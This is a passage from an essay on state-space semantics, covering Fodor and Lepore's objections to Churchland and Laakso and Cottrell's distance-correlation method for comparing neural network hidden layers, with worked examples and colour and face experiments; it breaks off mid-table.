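The causal answer has another weakness. According to Fonseca, Churchland conceded in 1998 that his earlier account may have been implicitly empiricist and that it had trouble with differences between individuals. The causal links between neurons and the world vary greatly from one person to the next, and so does the number of neurons, even close to the sense organs. If the content of each axis depends on the causes that act on a particular neuron, no two people have the same set of axes. Causes might explain how each person's axes get their meaning, but those meanings would still differ between people.

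### Nebraska and Guadalajara

Fodor and Lepore's third question would remain even if every dimension had a clear meaning. Suppose our concepts of Nebraska differ in only one respect. You believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. In Fodor and Lepore's terms, your space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara that mine lacks. Churchland's measure applies only to positions in the same space, so the distance between our concepts is undefined.

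The obvious remedy is to deal with the missing coordinate. Suppose we both give Nebraska 0.9 for flatness and 0.2 for population, and you also give it 0.6 for closeness to Guadalajara. We could compare your three numbers with my two in at least three ways.

| Treatment of my missing coordinate | My concept | Distance from yours, (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the third axis for both of us | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.0 |
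| Fill in 0 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.6 |
| Fill in the middle value | (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.1 |

The geometry gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Filling in zero credits me with a belief I don't have, that Nebraska is as far from Guadalajara as the scale allows. Filling in 0.5 also credits me with an opinion. Ignoring the axis seems more sensible, but it means deciding that beliefs about Guadalajara play no part in the concept of Nebraska. The analytic/synthetic distinction was supposed to justify decisions like this. Without it, Fodor and Lepore ask, if people must share some beliefs to share a concept, what stops us from requiring them to share all their beliefs?

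Two people can disagree even when they have the same axes. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people both consider being well read relevant when judging philosophers and engineers. One thinks it matters for philosophers and hardly at all for engineers, and the other thinks the reverse. They weight the same axis differently, and there is no agreed rule for working out how much this separates their concepts.

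The problem looks minor in the Nebraska example because the extra belief is trivial, but often the differences are large. Fonseca compares a vet's concept of a dog with that of someone who knows little about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of two people's concepts of their grandmothers, who differ in name, appearance, age and character. It follows Calvo Garzon in concluding that the measured similarity between the two activation patterns is bound to be very low, a problem he called the collateral information challenge in a later paper. That conclusion seems too strong, since the two concepts also have a good deal in common. Both people will think of an older woman who is the mother of one of their parents. Whether such shared information outweighs the differences depends on how much each piece counts, which nobody has managed to specify.

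Churchland's 1996 reply bears on this problem only indirectly. According to Fonseca, Churchland said that connectionism does not try to solve Fodor and Lepore's semantic problem, which concerns language. He wanted to explain a kind of cognition found throughout the animal kingdom, and he saw human language as one of its latest and perhaps less important products. Fodor and Lepore took the positions along a semantic dimension to correspond to beliefs, but the activation space of a rat or a network need not contain anything like beliefs.

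This affects the Nebraska example. When a person learns about Guadalajara, existing connections between neurons change strength, but no new neuron grows for it. The activation patterns for Nebraska and many other things shift, while the number of neural axes stays the same. So if the dimensions are neurons, a difference in belief need not create a difference in dimensions, though it can still change where the concepts lie. Two brains also have different numbers of neurons regardless of what the two people believe.

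The reply also makes Churchland's claims more modest. Fonseca, who is sympathetic to a semantics below the level of language, complains that Churchland tried both to offer a minimal theory of animal cognition and to meet Fodor and Lepore's demands on a theory of human concepts. Fonseca adds that activating a vector isn't enough for having a concept. A person can recall the concept of a dog and reason with it when no dog is around, whereas a simple classifying network responds only to its current input. So if the reply works by setting human concepts aside, it doesn't explain how two people can share the concept of Nebraska.

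### Which step could Churchland reject?

Churchland can't escape the argument at the third step by saying that the dimensions are neurons, which have no meanings to compare. The second step would then require two brains to have the same neurons before they could share a space, which would make it even harder for them to share concepts. According to Fonseca, Fodor and Lepore also anticipated this reply in their 1992 chapter. They said that if the dimensions express only psychophysical or neurological quantities, Churchland isn't offering a semantics, because a semantics classifies mental states by their content and not by their causes.

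Churchland could instead accept the first four steps and resist the fifth. He would have to say when two dimensions have the same meaning, but this is a smaller task than saying when any two concepts do. If causal relations to the world fixed the meanings of a few dozen dimensions, and distances then fixed those of thousands of other concepts, the theory would have achieved something. Prinz's defence of empiricism suggests this kind of response. Fodor and Lepore are too quick to assume that needing some account of sameness returns Churchland to the original problem. However, the response works only if people have the same dimensions, and Churchland's own remarks about individual differences count against that.

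The first step is easier to challenge. It says that concepts are similar only if they have similar positions in the same space, which is a fair statement of Churchland's original view. But a set of points also has geometrical properties that don't depend on the axes, such as the distances between the points. Drawing a new grid over a map changes the coordinates of every town but not the distances between them. A surveyor can compare those distances with the distances on a different map without knowing how either grid was drawn.

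Laakso and Cottrell agree with Fodor and Lepore that, in state-space semantics, the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to other representations. But they argue that two spaces can still be compared, because two sets of points can have similar distances among themselves even if no axis of one space matches any axis of the other. By 1998, Churchland had moved to a similar position. Calvo Garzon quotes him as saying that a point's content depends on its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

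If a defender gives up the first step, it no longer matters which properties the axes stand for, or whether they stand for any. Differences in background belief still matter, because they can change the distances among the points. The defender also needs a way to compare those distances when one network has three hidden units and another has eighty.

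## How can two networks be compared without matching their units?

Laakso and Cottrell measured distances only within each network, then compared the two sets of distances. This avoids having to measure how far a point in one activation space is from a point in the other. They reasoned that if closeness in activation space captures content, as state-space semantics claims, then points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations. Philosophers dispute that step, but the measurement doesn't depend on it.

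### From activations to a score

To compare two trained networks, an experimenter first presents the same $m$ inputs to both, without training them further, and records the activation vectors in their hidden layers. Network X produces the vectors $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_m$ and network Y produces $\mathbf{y}_1,\dots,\mathbf{y}_m$, where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are responses to the same input.

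The next step is to calculate the Euclidean distance between every two vectors in network X,

$$d^X_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2},$$

where $k$ runs over the hidden units. Each of the $m$ vectors pairs with $m-1$ others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are $m(m-1)/2$ distances. The 79 letter-to-sound pairings in NETtalk, for example, would give 3,081. Doing the same for network Y gives a second list of the same length, however many units Y has. Researchers now call such a set of distances the layer's representational geometry.

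The last step is to correlate the two lists:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d^X_{ij}-\bar d^X\right)\left(d^Y_{ij}-\bar d^Y\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d^X_{ij}-\bar d^X\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d^Y_{ij}-\bar d^Y\right)^2}}.$$

Here $\bar d^X$ and $\bar d^Y$ are the average distances in the two networks. The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$. It is high when pairs of inputs that are further apart than average in one network are also further apart than average in the other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two lists of distances have no linear relation. "Distance correlation" is a natural name for the score, but in probability theory that name refers to a different statistic.

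### Three networks and three colours

Three invented networks show how the score behaves. Each has responded to a red, a yellow and a blue sample. Networks A and C have two hidden units, and network B has three.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Yellow | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| Blue | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.2, 1.0, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4) |
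| Red to yellow | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red to blue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Yellow to blue | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every distance in B is exactly twice the corresponding distance in A, so the two sets of distances correlate at 1. B has an extra unit, and its first unit gives the same activation for all three colours, but neither affects the correlation.

The average distance is 0.4 in both A and C. A's distances differ from the average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and C's by 0, −0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.01. The squared differences add up to 0.02 in each network, so the correlation is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Yellow and blue are the furthest apart in both networks, but the networks differ in which of the two colors is closer to red.

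Scores can also be negative. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, illustrates this with arrangements of four points. A mildly distorted copy of one arrangement scores 0.74 against the original, while an arrangement in which one point's furthest neighbour has become its nearest scores −0.33.

### Why a number was better than a tree

Before this, researchers usually compared hidden layers by looking at diagrams. Diagrams of the weights did not help much. Shultz and Elman observed in 1993 that the most notable features of these diagrams were often their complexity and their variation between networks that had learned the same problem. Cluster trees like NETtalk's worked better, and Laakso and Cottrell did not object to comparing them by eye. But two trees side by side do not show how similar the networks are, and Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to measure the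 similarity of two trees rigorously.

A tree also leaves out some of the distances. Under Sejnowski and Rosenberg's largest-distance rule, red and yellow join first in network A, at 0.3, and blue joins them at 0.5. The tree omits the distance of 0.4 between red and blue, and it would be the same if that distance were 0.35 or 0.45. The correlation uses all three distances.

### What can change without changing the score

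Laakso and Cottrell point out that a comparison based only on distances is invariant to translation, rotation and reflection of the whole space. A translation adds the same amount to a given unit's activation for every input, and that amount cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. Rotation and reflection preserve the distance between any two points.

Exchanging two hidden units is one kind of reflection. The two vowel-and-consonant networks with exchanged units therefore have a distance correlation of 1, even though they looked very different when compared axis by axis. Rotations can mix the units together. If two inputs produce the vectors (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), only the first unit distinguishes them. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the activations differ by about 0.42 on each unit, but the points are still 0.6 apart. The distance correlation can therefore be 1 even when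 no unit in one network has the same function as any unit in the other.

Correlating the two lists of distances, rather than subtracting one from the other, removes the effect of overall scale, so B matches A perfectly even though B's distances are twice as long.

Distances can be compared between networks with different numbers of units, because the distance between two points is a single number however many axes there are. Adding a unit can still change the distances, for example if it duplicates a unit whose activation varies from input to input. Laakso and Cottrell say that the number of dimensions can differ so long as the distances between points are preserved.

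They do not mention that adding the same amount to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged, even though it alters the shape. For example, a network with distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 has a correlation of 1 with A, because each distance is 0.5 longer than A's. But A's three points form a triangle with a right angle at red, and in the other network that angle is about 72 degrees. So a score of 1 means that the distances have a perfect linear relation, which is slightly weaker than having the same shape.

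Churchland had a formula of his own, which gives quite different answers. Townsend reports that Churchland pictured the prototypes in a network's activation space as the corners of a solid, and compared two networks by the lengths of the corresponding edges:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\text{average of }\frac{|d^X_{ij}-d^Y_{ij}|}{d^X_{ij}+d^Y_{ij}}.$$

For the three colours, this formula gives a similarity of 0.67 between A and B and 0.90 between A and C. It rates C as more like A than B is because B's larger scale lowers its score. Merely stretching one network's space would therefore lower the similarity, which is a poor reason to call two networks different. Townsend tested both formulas, found that they could disagree, and preferred Laakso and Cottrell's as more sensitive to the relevant structure. Churchland himself adopted their method instead of applying his own.

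### Comparing the order of the distances

Accounts differ on the statistic used in Laakso and Cottrell's longer paper, *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). Townsend, who repeated the experiments, describes it as Pearson's $r$. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes a comparison of rank orders. In Shea's account, each network's pairs of inputs are ranked from closest to furthest apart, and the score depends on how well the two rankings match, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a perfect mismatch.

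Shea calls the statistic "Guzman Point Alienation", apparently a slip for Guttman's point alienation, after Louis Guttman, a social scientist who worked on fitting spatial arrangements to the rank order of similarity data. Guttman's coefficient of monotonicity shows how such a score can work. If $a$ and $a'$ are two entries in the first network's list, and $b$ and $b'$ are the corresponding entries in the second's, the coefficient is

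$$\mu=\frac{\sum (a-a')(b-b')}{\sum |a-a'|\,|b-b'|},$$

with both sums taken over every two entries. A product in the top line is positive when the networks put the two distances in the same order, and negative when they put them in opposite orders. If the order always agrees, the top and bottom lines are equal and the score is 1.

Replacing the distances with their ranks gives 1, 2, 3 for network A and 2, 1, 3 for network C. The three products are −1, 2 and 2, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The distances in A and B have the same order, so their score is still 1.

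The two approaches give different results when distances have the same order but very different proportions. Consider a network in which red and yellow are 0.1 apart, red and blue 0.9, and yellow and blue 0.95. Its distances have the same order as A's, so the rank-based score is 1, while Pearson's $r$ is 0.89. Shea considers it an advantage that the rank-based score depends only on the order of the distances. This makes sense if one suspects that the size of a distance is partly an accident of how the units respond. But the score doesn't reflect that red and yellow nearly coincide in the new network, whereas in A they are only slightly closer than the other pairs.

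### Which inputs to compare

Both versions require knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other, so Laakso and Cottrell assume that each point can be labelled with the stimulus that produced it. Network C's three points are in the same places as network A's, but the labels for yellow and blue are swapped, and this alone reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

According to Townsend, Churchland thought that two of his solids could be matched without a common reference point because there would generally be only one way to fit them together. A and C do fit together in only one way, but that fit puts A's yellow on C's blue, so without labels even a perfect fit can pair the wrong colours.

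The inputs to the two networks must come from the same things, but they can be encoded differently. One network might receive a colour sample as a dozen decimals and another as a string of ones and zeros, as long as the experimenter knows that both codes describe the same sample. The equivalent for two people would be to show them both the same object. An input that only one network or person can take in has to be left out, because there is nothing to compare it with. So the method can handle Fodor and Lepore's case of the person who has never heard of Guadalajara only by leaving Guadalajara out of the comparison. Shea adds that Laakso and Cottrell restrict their test to networks that were trained in the same environment and give the same outputs for the same samples.

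The score also depends on which distances are compared. Townsend compared twenty networks, each with 80 hidden units, that had learned to recognise ten people from eight photographs of each. The average correlation was 0.94 across all the photographs, 0.81 when each person was represented by a single average point, and 0.66 for only the distances between photographs of the same person.

The training probably explains part of the high first figure. The 80 photographs give 3,160 pairs, and 280 of these are two pictures of the same person. Every network was trained to give both pictures the same name, which likely brings them close together in all twenty hidden layers. That would raise the overall correlation even if the networks were less consistent in which people they represented as similar.

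### Does every distance matter equally?

Laakso and Cottrell's measure also treats a given distance as equally important wherever it occurs in a layer. Shea objects that the next layer may respond strongly to a small distance in one region and hardly at all to a larger one elsewhere.

This can happen even in a tiny network. Suppose a hidden unit connects to an output unit with a weight of 20, and the output unit uses the same activation function as NETtalk's units. Hidden activations of 0 and 0.1 produce outputs of 0.50 and 0.88. Hidden activations of 0.3 and 0.4 are just as far apart, but produce outputs of 0.998 and 0.9997. The first difference could change the network's answer, while the second has almost no effect.

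Stretching a network's state space along one axis can change the result of the comparison even when the network's behaviour stays the same. If network A's hidden units pass on positive totals unchanged, then doubling everything that goes into the second unit and halving its outgoing weights doesn't affect the network's behaviour. But the distances become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.72, and their correlation with the original distances is only 0.37, lower than the 0.5 between A and C, which disagree about the colours. The invariance to scale doesn't help here, because it applies only when every axis is stretched equally.

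Shea's remedy is what he calls processing topography analysis, which maps a hidden layer by the differences that distances make to the next layer's response. He offers it as a way to refine clusters of activation vectors, since in his own version of state-space semantics it is clusters, and not individual units, that carry content. He suggests one way of doing it:

1. For every point in the activation space, including points that no input has produced, find how much a small movement away from it changes the next layer's response.
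2. Choose a threshold for what counts as a large change, and use it to mark where the space is discontinuous.
3. Adjust the threshold until these discontinuities divide the space into a reasonable number of regions, roughly as many as there were clusters to begin with.
4. Merge clusters that lie in the same region and split any that cross a discontinuity, unless doing so would make their contents needlessly complicated.

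In the tiny network, the points at 0.3 and 0.4 would fall in one region, because small movements there barely change the output. Shea presents the procedure as a suggestion whose usefulness has to be tested on real networks. If the contents of the clusters help determine their boundaries in the last step, those boundaries can't be independent evidence for the contents.

Shea gives no formula for reweighting the distances in Laakso and Cottrell's score. The simplest formula would replace each distance in the hidden layer with the resulting difference in output. This would remove the effect of stretching a single unit, but any two networks with identical outputs would then score 1, whatever their hidden layers were like. A useful correction would have to take the next layer into account without comparing only the networks' outputs.

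## What did Laakso and Cottrell's experiments find?

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on small networks that learned to name colours. They treated networks with different input codes as different species, whose sense organs respond to light differently. They asked whether networks of different species that gave colours the same names would also represent colours similarly in their hidden layers, and whether networks of the same species would do so even with different numbers of hidden units.

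The inputs came from a database of 627 colour samples, each red, yellow, green, blue or purple. For each sample, an instrument had measured the intensity of the light at 61 wavelengths, spaced 5 nanometres apart across the visible spectrum. Every network had five output units, one for each colour name, and learned by backpropagation.

### Four codes for the same colours

In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of the 61 readings for each sample and built four kinds of input.

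| Encoding | Input units | What the units carry |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each reading as a decimal between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading as an eight-digit binary number |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading as a bump of activation spread over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit |

The sequential code contains no measurements of light. It can still help a network to name colours, because the database listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows. But the code is awkward because it spaces consecutive samples unevenly. Samples 458 and 459 are 0.1 apart, while samples 459 and 460 are about 0.91 apart, because the last digit drops from 9 to 0.

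For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide which weights to keep. Then they presented all 627 samples to each trained network, which gave 196,251 pairwise distances per network, and correlated each network's distances with those of every other network.

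Networks that shared an encoding always correlated above 0.87. Networks with the real, binary and Gaussian encodings also correlated with one another above 0.8, but somewhat less with the sequential networks. Cluster trees of the hidden layers grouped the colours much as people would, whereas trees of the real, binary and Gaussian inputs scattered colours that people would group together, such as the greens.

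Agreement between species is more impressive when their inputs differ more. The real, binary and Gaussian codes all encode the same twelve readings. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the distances between inputs to differ a good deal from code to code, but those for the real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, so these two species differed little even before training. The binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6, and training raised the agreement to above 0.8. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, which makes the sequential networks the best test of the claim. They agreed least with the others, although training still brought their hidden layers much closer to those of the other networks than their inputs had been.

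### From three hidden units to ten

In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the hidden layer from 1 unit to 10. They used only two encodings, a real code with all 61 readings and a modified sequential code. They also trained ten extra networks with five hidden units on each encoding, to see how much difference the random starting weights made.

The networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. This probably had more to do with the training than with any limit on what two units can do, since Townsend later included two-unit networks in a group of 120 that named the same samples with an average accuracy of 99.9%. The average correlations for Laakso and Cottrell's larger networks were as follows.

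| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 3 to 10 units with one another | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Ten hidden layers of 5 units with one another | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layers of 3 to 10 units with their own inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |
| Ten hidden layers of 5 units with their own inputs | 0.202 | 0.325 |

Changing the number of hidden units made about as little difference as changing the starting weights. At least for this task, a network with three hidden units and one with ten can arrange the same samples in nearly the same way. The low correlations with the inputs also show that the networks did not simply copy the inputs' arrangement.

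However, the hidden layers correlated at only about 0.3 between the two encodings. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely reason was that these networks had trained for less time. In the first experiment, training could run for up to 10,000 passes through the samples, and stopped early only if the network had gone as long without improving as it had taken to reach its best result. In the second, training stopped after 500 or more passes if the last 50 had brought no improvement. The explanation is plausible, but they had also changed the two input codes and begun to shuffle the samples, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

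This result also limits what we can conclude from the other correlations. The networks that scored 0.93 had the same inputs as well as the same colour names. When only the names were the same, most of the agreement disappeared. Laakso and Cottrell nevertheless concluded that their measure was a robust criterion of content similarity. They also concluded that individuals with different sense organs may represent the world in similar ways, a claim that rests mainly on the first experiment.

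### The longer paper of 2000

The 2000 paper presented the same two kinds of experiment to philosophers, with a worked example that Calvo Garzon reproduces. A network with one hidden unit represents three things, A, B and C, by activations of 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them by (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances from A to B, A to C and B to C are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network, and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second. Pearson's $r$ for the two sets of distances is 0.91, although B lies halfway between A and C in the first network and off the line between them in the second.

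According to Townsend, the correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.9 in the longer paper, slightly higher than the 0.87 of 1998. He repeated all the experiments and got similar results, so the basic finding is reproducible. He attributed the small differences to chance and to training settings missing from the paper. Shea says that all the trained networks with at least three hidden units arranged the samples similarly. On the 1998 figures, that is true of networks with the same encoding, but it is too strong for the second experiment's comparison of real and sequential networks.

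### How much of the score comes from the colour names?

Every network in these experiments learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours. Suppose a network does this by moving all the samples of each colour to nearly the same point, with the five points equally far apart. The distance is then close to zero between two samples of the same colour, and about the same larger number between any two samples of different colours. Any other network with five such clusters has nearly the same distances, apart from scale, so the two networks' distances correlate at nearly 1. The samples within each cluster could be arranged in unrelated ways in the two networks without lowering the correlation much.

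The clusters needn't even be very tight. About a fifth of the pairs in the colour data are two samples of the same colour. Let same-colour distances average 0.2 and different-colour distances average 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the two networks agree about nothing else. The correlation is then the share of the variation in the distances that comes from the gap between the two averages:

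$$r=\frac{0.2\times 0.8\times(1-0.2)^2}{0.2\times 0.8\times(1-0.2)^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.1024}{0.1124}\approx 0.91.$$

This is close to the scores that Laakso and Cottrell reported, and it comes entirely from agreement about which samples have the same name.

Networks with three hidden units can't have exactly this arrangement, because a space with three axes has room for at most four equally spaced points, the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Some colours have to be further apart than others, and which ones might differ between networks. But such a difference lowers their correlation over all the samples surprisingly little. For example, one network could have red, yellow and green at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1, and blue and purple above and below the triangle, each at a distance of 1 from all three corners. Nine of the ten distances between colours are then 1, and the distance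 between blue and purple is about 1.63. A second network could have the same arrangement, except that red and green are the two colours furthest apart. If the clusters are tight, the networks still correlate at 0.85 over all the samples. Over just the ten distances between colours, they correlate at −0.11.

So two networks can score above 0.8 on Laakso and Cottrell's measure when they merely distinguish the same colours, with almost no agreement about which colours are alike. This matters for state-space semantics, in which similar concepts lie close together.

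The correlation of 0.3 in the second experiment shows that sharing names isn't always enough for a high score. To name a colour correctly, an output unit only needs the samples of that colour to lie on one side of a boundary in the hidden layer's activation space. Those samples can still be widely spread, and then other differences between the networks affect the score more. Longer training probably tightens the clusters, which would fit Laakso and Cottrell's explanation of the low figure. But if so, some of the higher agreement in the first experiment may have come from tighter clusters rather than from similar representations of how the colours are related.

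One way to separate these effects is to measure the distances before the network learns any names. In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, the experimenters first trained networks to reproduce their inputs, which encoded eight lines, and measured the distances between the hidden layer's activation vectors for every pair of lines. These distances served as a baseline for the effects of learning categories. A similar baseline for the colour samples would show how much two networks agree before they learn any names.

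### Townsend's separate scores

Townsend's three scores for his face networks are another way to separate the effects. He calculated one for all the photographs, one for the people's average points, and one for photographs of the same person. If two networks share only their labels, the first score can be high while the other two are near zero.

He found this when he made the hidden layers smaller. Besides the twenty networks with 80 hidden units, he trained 105 smaller ones on the same ten people, five for each size from 5 to 25 hidden units. He then repeated the whole experiment with eleven pictures of each of fifteen other people. Every group of networks correctly identified between 91% and 99% of the photographs he had kept out of training.

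| Distances compared | 80 units, ten people | 80 units, fifteen people | 5–25 units, ten people | 5–25 units, fifteen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between each person's average point | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks look fairly similar by Laakso and Cottrell's measure, but they had almost nothing in common in which people they placed close together. Their similarity lay in separating one person's photographs from another's, which training had required. These figures are the clearest evidence that shared labels can inflate the score.

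The larger networks had much more in common. They placed people at similar relative distances from one another, although nobody had trained them to place one person nearer to a second than to a third. Perhaps a wider hidden layer preserves more of the similarities among the photographs. Townsend thought it unclear whether these relations matched human judgements of likeness. In one network, he compared the two people whose average points were closest with the two whose points were furthest apart, and was not sure that people would find the first pair more alike.

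He then returned to Laakso and Cottrell's 627 colour samples, with all 61 readings as input. One group of networks learned the five hues, as before. A second learned to sort the same samples into eight levels of lightness, and a third into seven levels of saturation, or how strong the colour is. This design changes the labels but not the inputs, the reverse of Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of the real and sequential encodings. In the table below, the first two rows come from Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment and the rest from Townsend.

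| Networks compared | Same inputs? | Same labels? | Correlation over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, real encoding, with one another | Yes | Yes | 0.93 |
| Hue, real encoding, with hue, sequential encoding | No | Yes | About 0.3 |
| Hue with one another | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Hue with lightness | Yes | No | 0.17 |
| Lightness with saturation | Yes | No | 0.33 |
| Hue with saturation | Yes | No | 0.57 |

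Neither the inputs nor the labels alone produced the high scores. Networks that received the same light readings arranged them quite differently when they were trained on different tasks, so the task clearly shapes the hidden layer.

Unlike the small face networks, the hue networks also agreed when Townsend used his other two scores. The average points for the five hues correlated at 0.92 between networks. Samples of a single hue correlated at 0.66, although the task did not require the networks to distinguish between them, so the agreement here goes beyond the names.

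Some of the hues' arrangement in the hidden layers was already present in the input light, however. Over all the samples, the hue networks' hidden layers correlated with their inputs at only 0.30, in line with the low figures in Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment. But when Townsend compared the average hidden point for each hue with the average input for that hue, the correlation was 0.76. The five hues are therefore placed relative to one another in substantially similar ways in the inputs and the hidden layers, despite the low overall correlation. Two networks could arrange the hues similarly largely because both preserve the arrangement in their shared inputs. Five hues give only ten distances to compare, though, so the 0.76 correlation is based on very little data.

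The lightness and saturation networks had even more similar average points, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. Their categories come in an order, so if each network arranges the levels from dark to light, or from weak to strong, the distances between levels will nearly always agree across networks. The five hues have no such simple order, so the hue networks' correlation of 0.92 is more informative.

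Townsend also compared the hue networks with others that had learned ten hues instead of five, from 421 readings per sample instead of 61. The correlation between the two groups was 0.90, both over the 627 samples they had in common and over the average points for the five shared hues. So the arrangement can stay largely the same with a finer input code and a finer set of names, as long as both codes describe the light. Townsend suggests that comparing averages could also work for networks that have never received the same samples, because an average can come from any examples of a category.

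### Different solutions to the same problem

Shea asks whether any two networks that learn the same task must have similar hidden layers, and cites work by Dawson and colleagues from 2000 as evidence that they need not. The task was to classify 8,124 mushrooms as edible or poisonous from 21 features. Dawson and colleagues first used a standard machine-learning method to make a decision tree, a series of questions about a mushroom's features that leads to an answer. To build the tree into one network, they trained it to give extra outputs along with its answer, while they trained a second network only to classify the mushrooms.

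They found that the first network's internal structure corresponded perfectly to the decision tree, but the second network had learned a different procedure. Shea takes the results to show that networks trained on the same task may arrange their activation vectors quite differently.

This is weaker evidence against Laakso and Cottrell than it first appears. The extra outputs meant that the two networks did not have quite the same training, and Townsend's colour networks show how much the required outputs can affect a hidden layer. Shea also notes that Dawson and colleagues did not use Laakso and Cottrell's measure, so their work doesn't show whether the score would have been low. If both networks had gathered the edible mushrooms into one tight cluster and the poisonous ones into another, the distances in one network would have correlated with those in the other at nearly 1, even though the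 networks had reached their answers by different procedures.

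## Does a shared arrangement of points amount to a shared meaning?

A high distance correlation shows that two hidden layers arrange the same inputs in similar ways, but this alone does not show that the two networks have the same concepts. In "Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity" (1998), Churchland argued that a shared arrangement is most of what sharing concepts requires. Fodor and Lepore replied the following year that Churchland had solved a problem about brains but wrongly took it to be a problem about meaning.

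### Churchland's revised account

By 1998, Churchland held that a point gets its content from its position among other points with content and from its causal relations to the environment, not from the axes. He imagined two networks that recognise faces from four extended families, the Hatfields, McCoys, Wilsons and Andersons. In each network, the prototype points for the four families form the corners of a solid. On this view, the networks have the same concepts if one solid can be turned, shifted or reflected so that its corners line up with the matching corners of the other, however different their hidden units are.

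Churchland extended the idea to recurrent networks that read sentences one word at a time. The successive states of such a network's hidden layer are points that form a trajectory. Calvo Garzon quotes Churchland's proposal that two of these networks have the same conceptual organisation if and only if some rotation, shift or reflection makes all their corresponding trajectories coincide perfectly. Churchland thought that this served as a theory of meaning because it gave "a criterion for accurate translation" from one individual's representations to another's.

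Paul Churchland took the experiments with colour networks to show that such matches occur, at least approximately. In *On the Contrary* (1998), a collection of essays by him and Patricia Churchland, he called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore.

Churchland later relied even more on the arrangement of points. In "Neurosemantics", a chapter of *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), and in *Plato's Camera* (2012), he treated a trained activation space as a map of some part of the world. Points on the map stand for kinds of thing, and the distances between them correspond to how alike those kinds are. A road map represents a whole road system through the arrangement of its lines, without a separate causal link from each road to each line. On this view, the senses mainly show where the present situation lies on the map, like the moving dot on a car's navigation screen.

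### Neurons, properties and engines

In praising the colour experiments, Churchland said that Laakso and Cottrell's method can compare networks despite differences in their connections, sensory inputs and *neural* dimensionality. Fodor and Lepore pointed to the word "neural", because their challenge had been about people whose *semantic* dimensions differ. The axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas positions in a semantic space correspond to what a person believes, so matching two neural spaces does not settle whether the beliefs match.

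According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland explained how two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare this to explaining how jets and diesels can both be engines, or how a piece of wood and a piece of plastic can both be pawns. The same puzzle comes up for anything that can be made in more than one way, so solving it doesn't explain anything specific to meaning.

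To draw conclusions about meanings from brain states, Churchland would need to argue that states in corresponding positions have similar contents. Physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, does not provide this argument. One version of it implies that two brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content. But points in two different networks may not be states of the same kind, since they only have corresponding positions in spaces that may have different numbers of axes.

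This objection is fair. Laakso and Cottrell measured closeness in activation space, and even a very high correlation between two sets of distances can't support the assumption that closeness captures content.

### Rocks that are alive

Fodor and Lepore argue that the missing step can't be supplied. They attribute to Churchland the claim that if my neural space is embedded in yours, my possible brain states are a subset of yours. One space is embedded in another if the larger one has all the axes of the smaller and more. The equivalent claim about meaning is that if my semantic space is embedded in yours, my concepts are embedded in yours. They think both claims are false.

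Fodor and Lepore challenge the claim about meaning by supposing that I have only three semantic dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You share these dimensions and agree with me about where rocks lie on them. But you also have a dimension for animacy, and you think rocks are highly animate, much more so than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that our concepts of a rock are still similar. If they are, we can add a dimension for abstractness and suppose that you also consider rocks about as abstract as numbers.

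They seem right about the rocks, but the example does not count against Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Suppose that on the three shared dimensions we both place ROCK at (0.9, 0.5, 0.7), BRICK at (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) and DOG at (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). On your extra dimension, animacy, rocks and dogs score 0.9 and bricks score 0.1.

| Pair of concepts | Distance in my space | Distance in yours |
|---|---|---|
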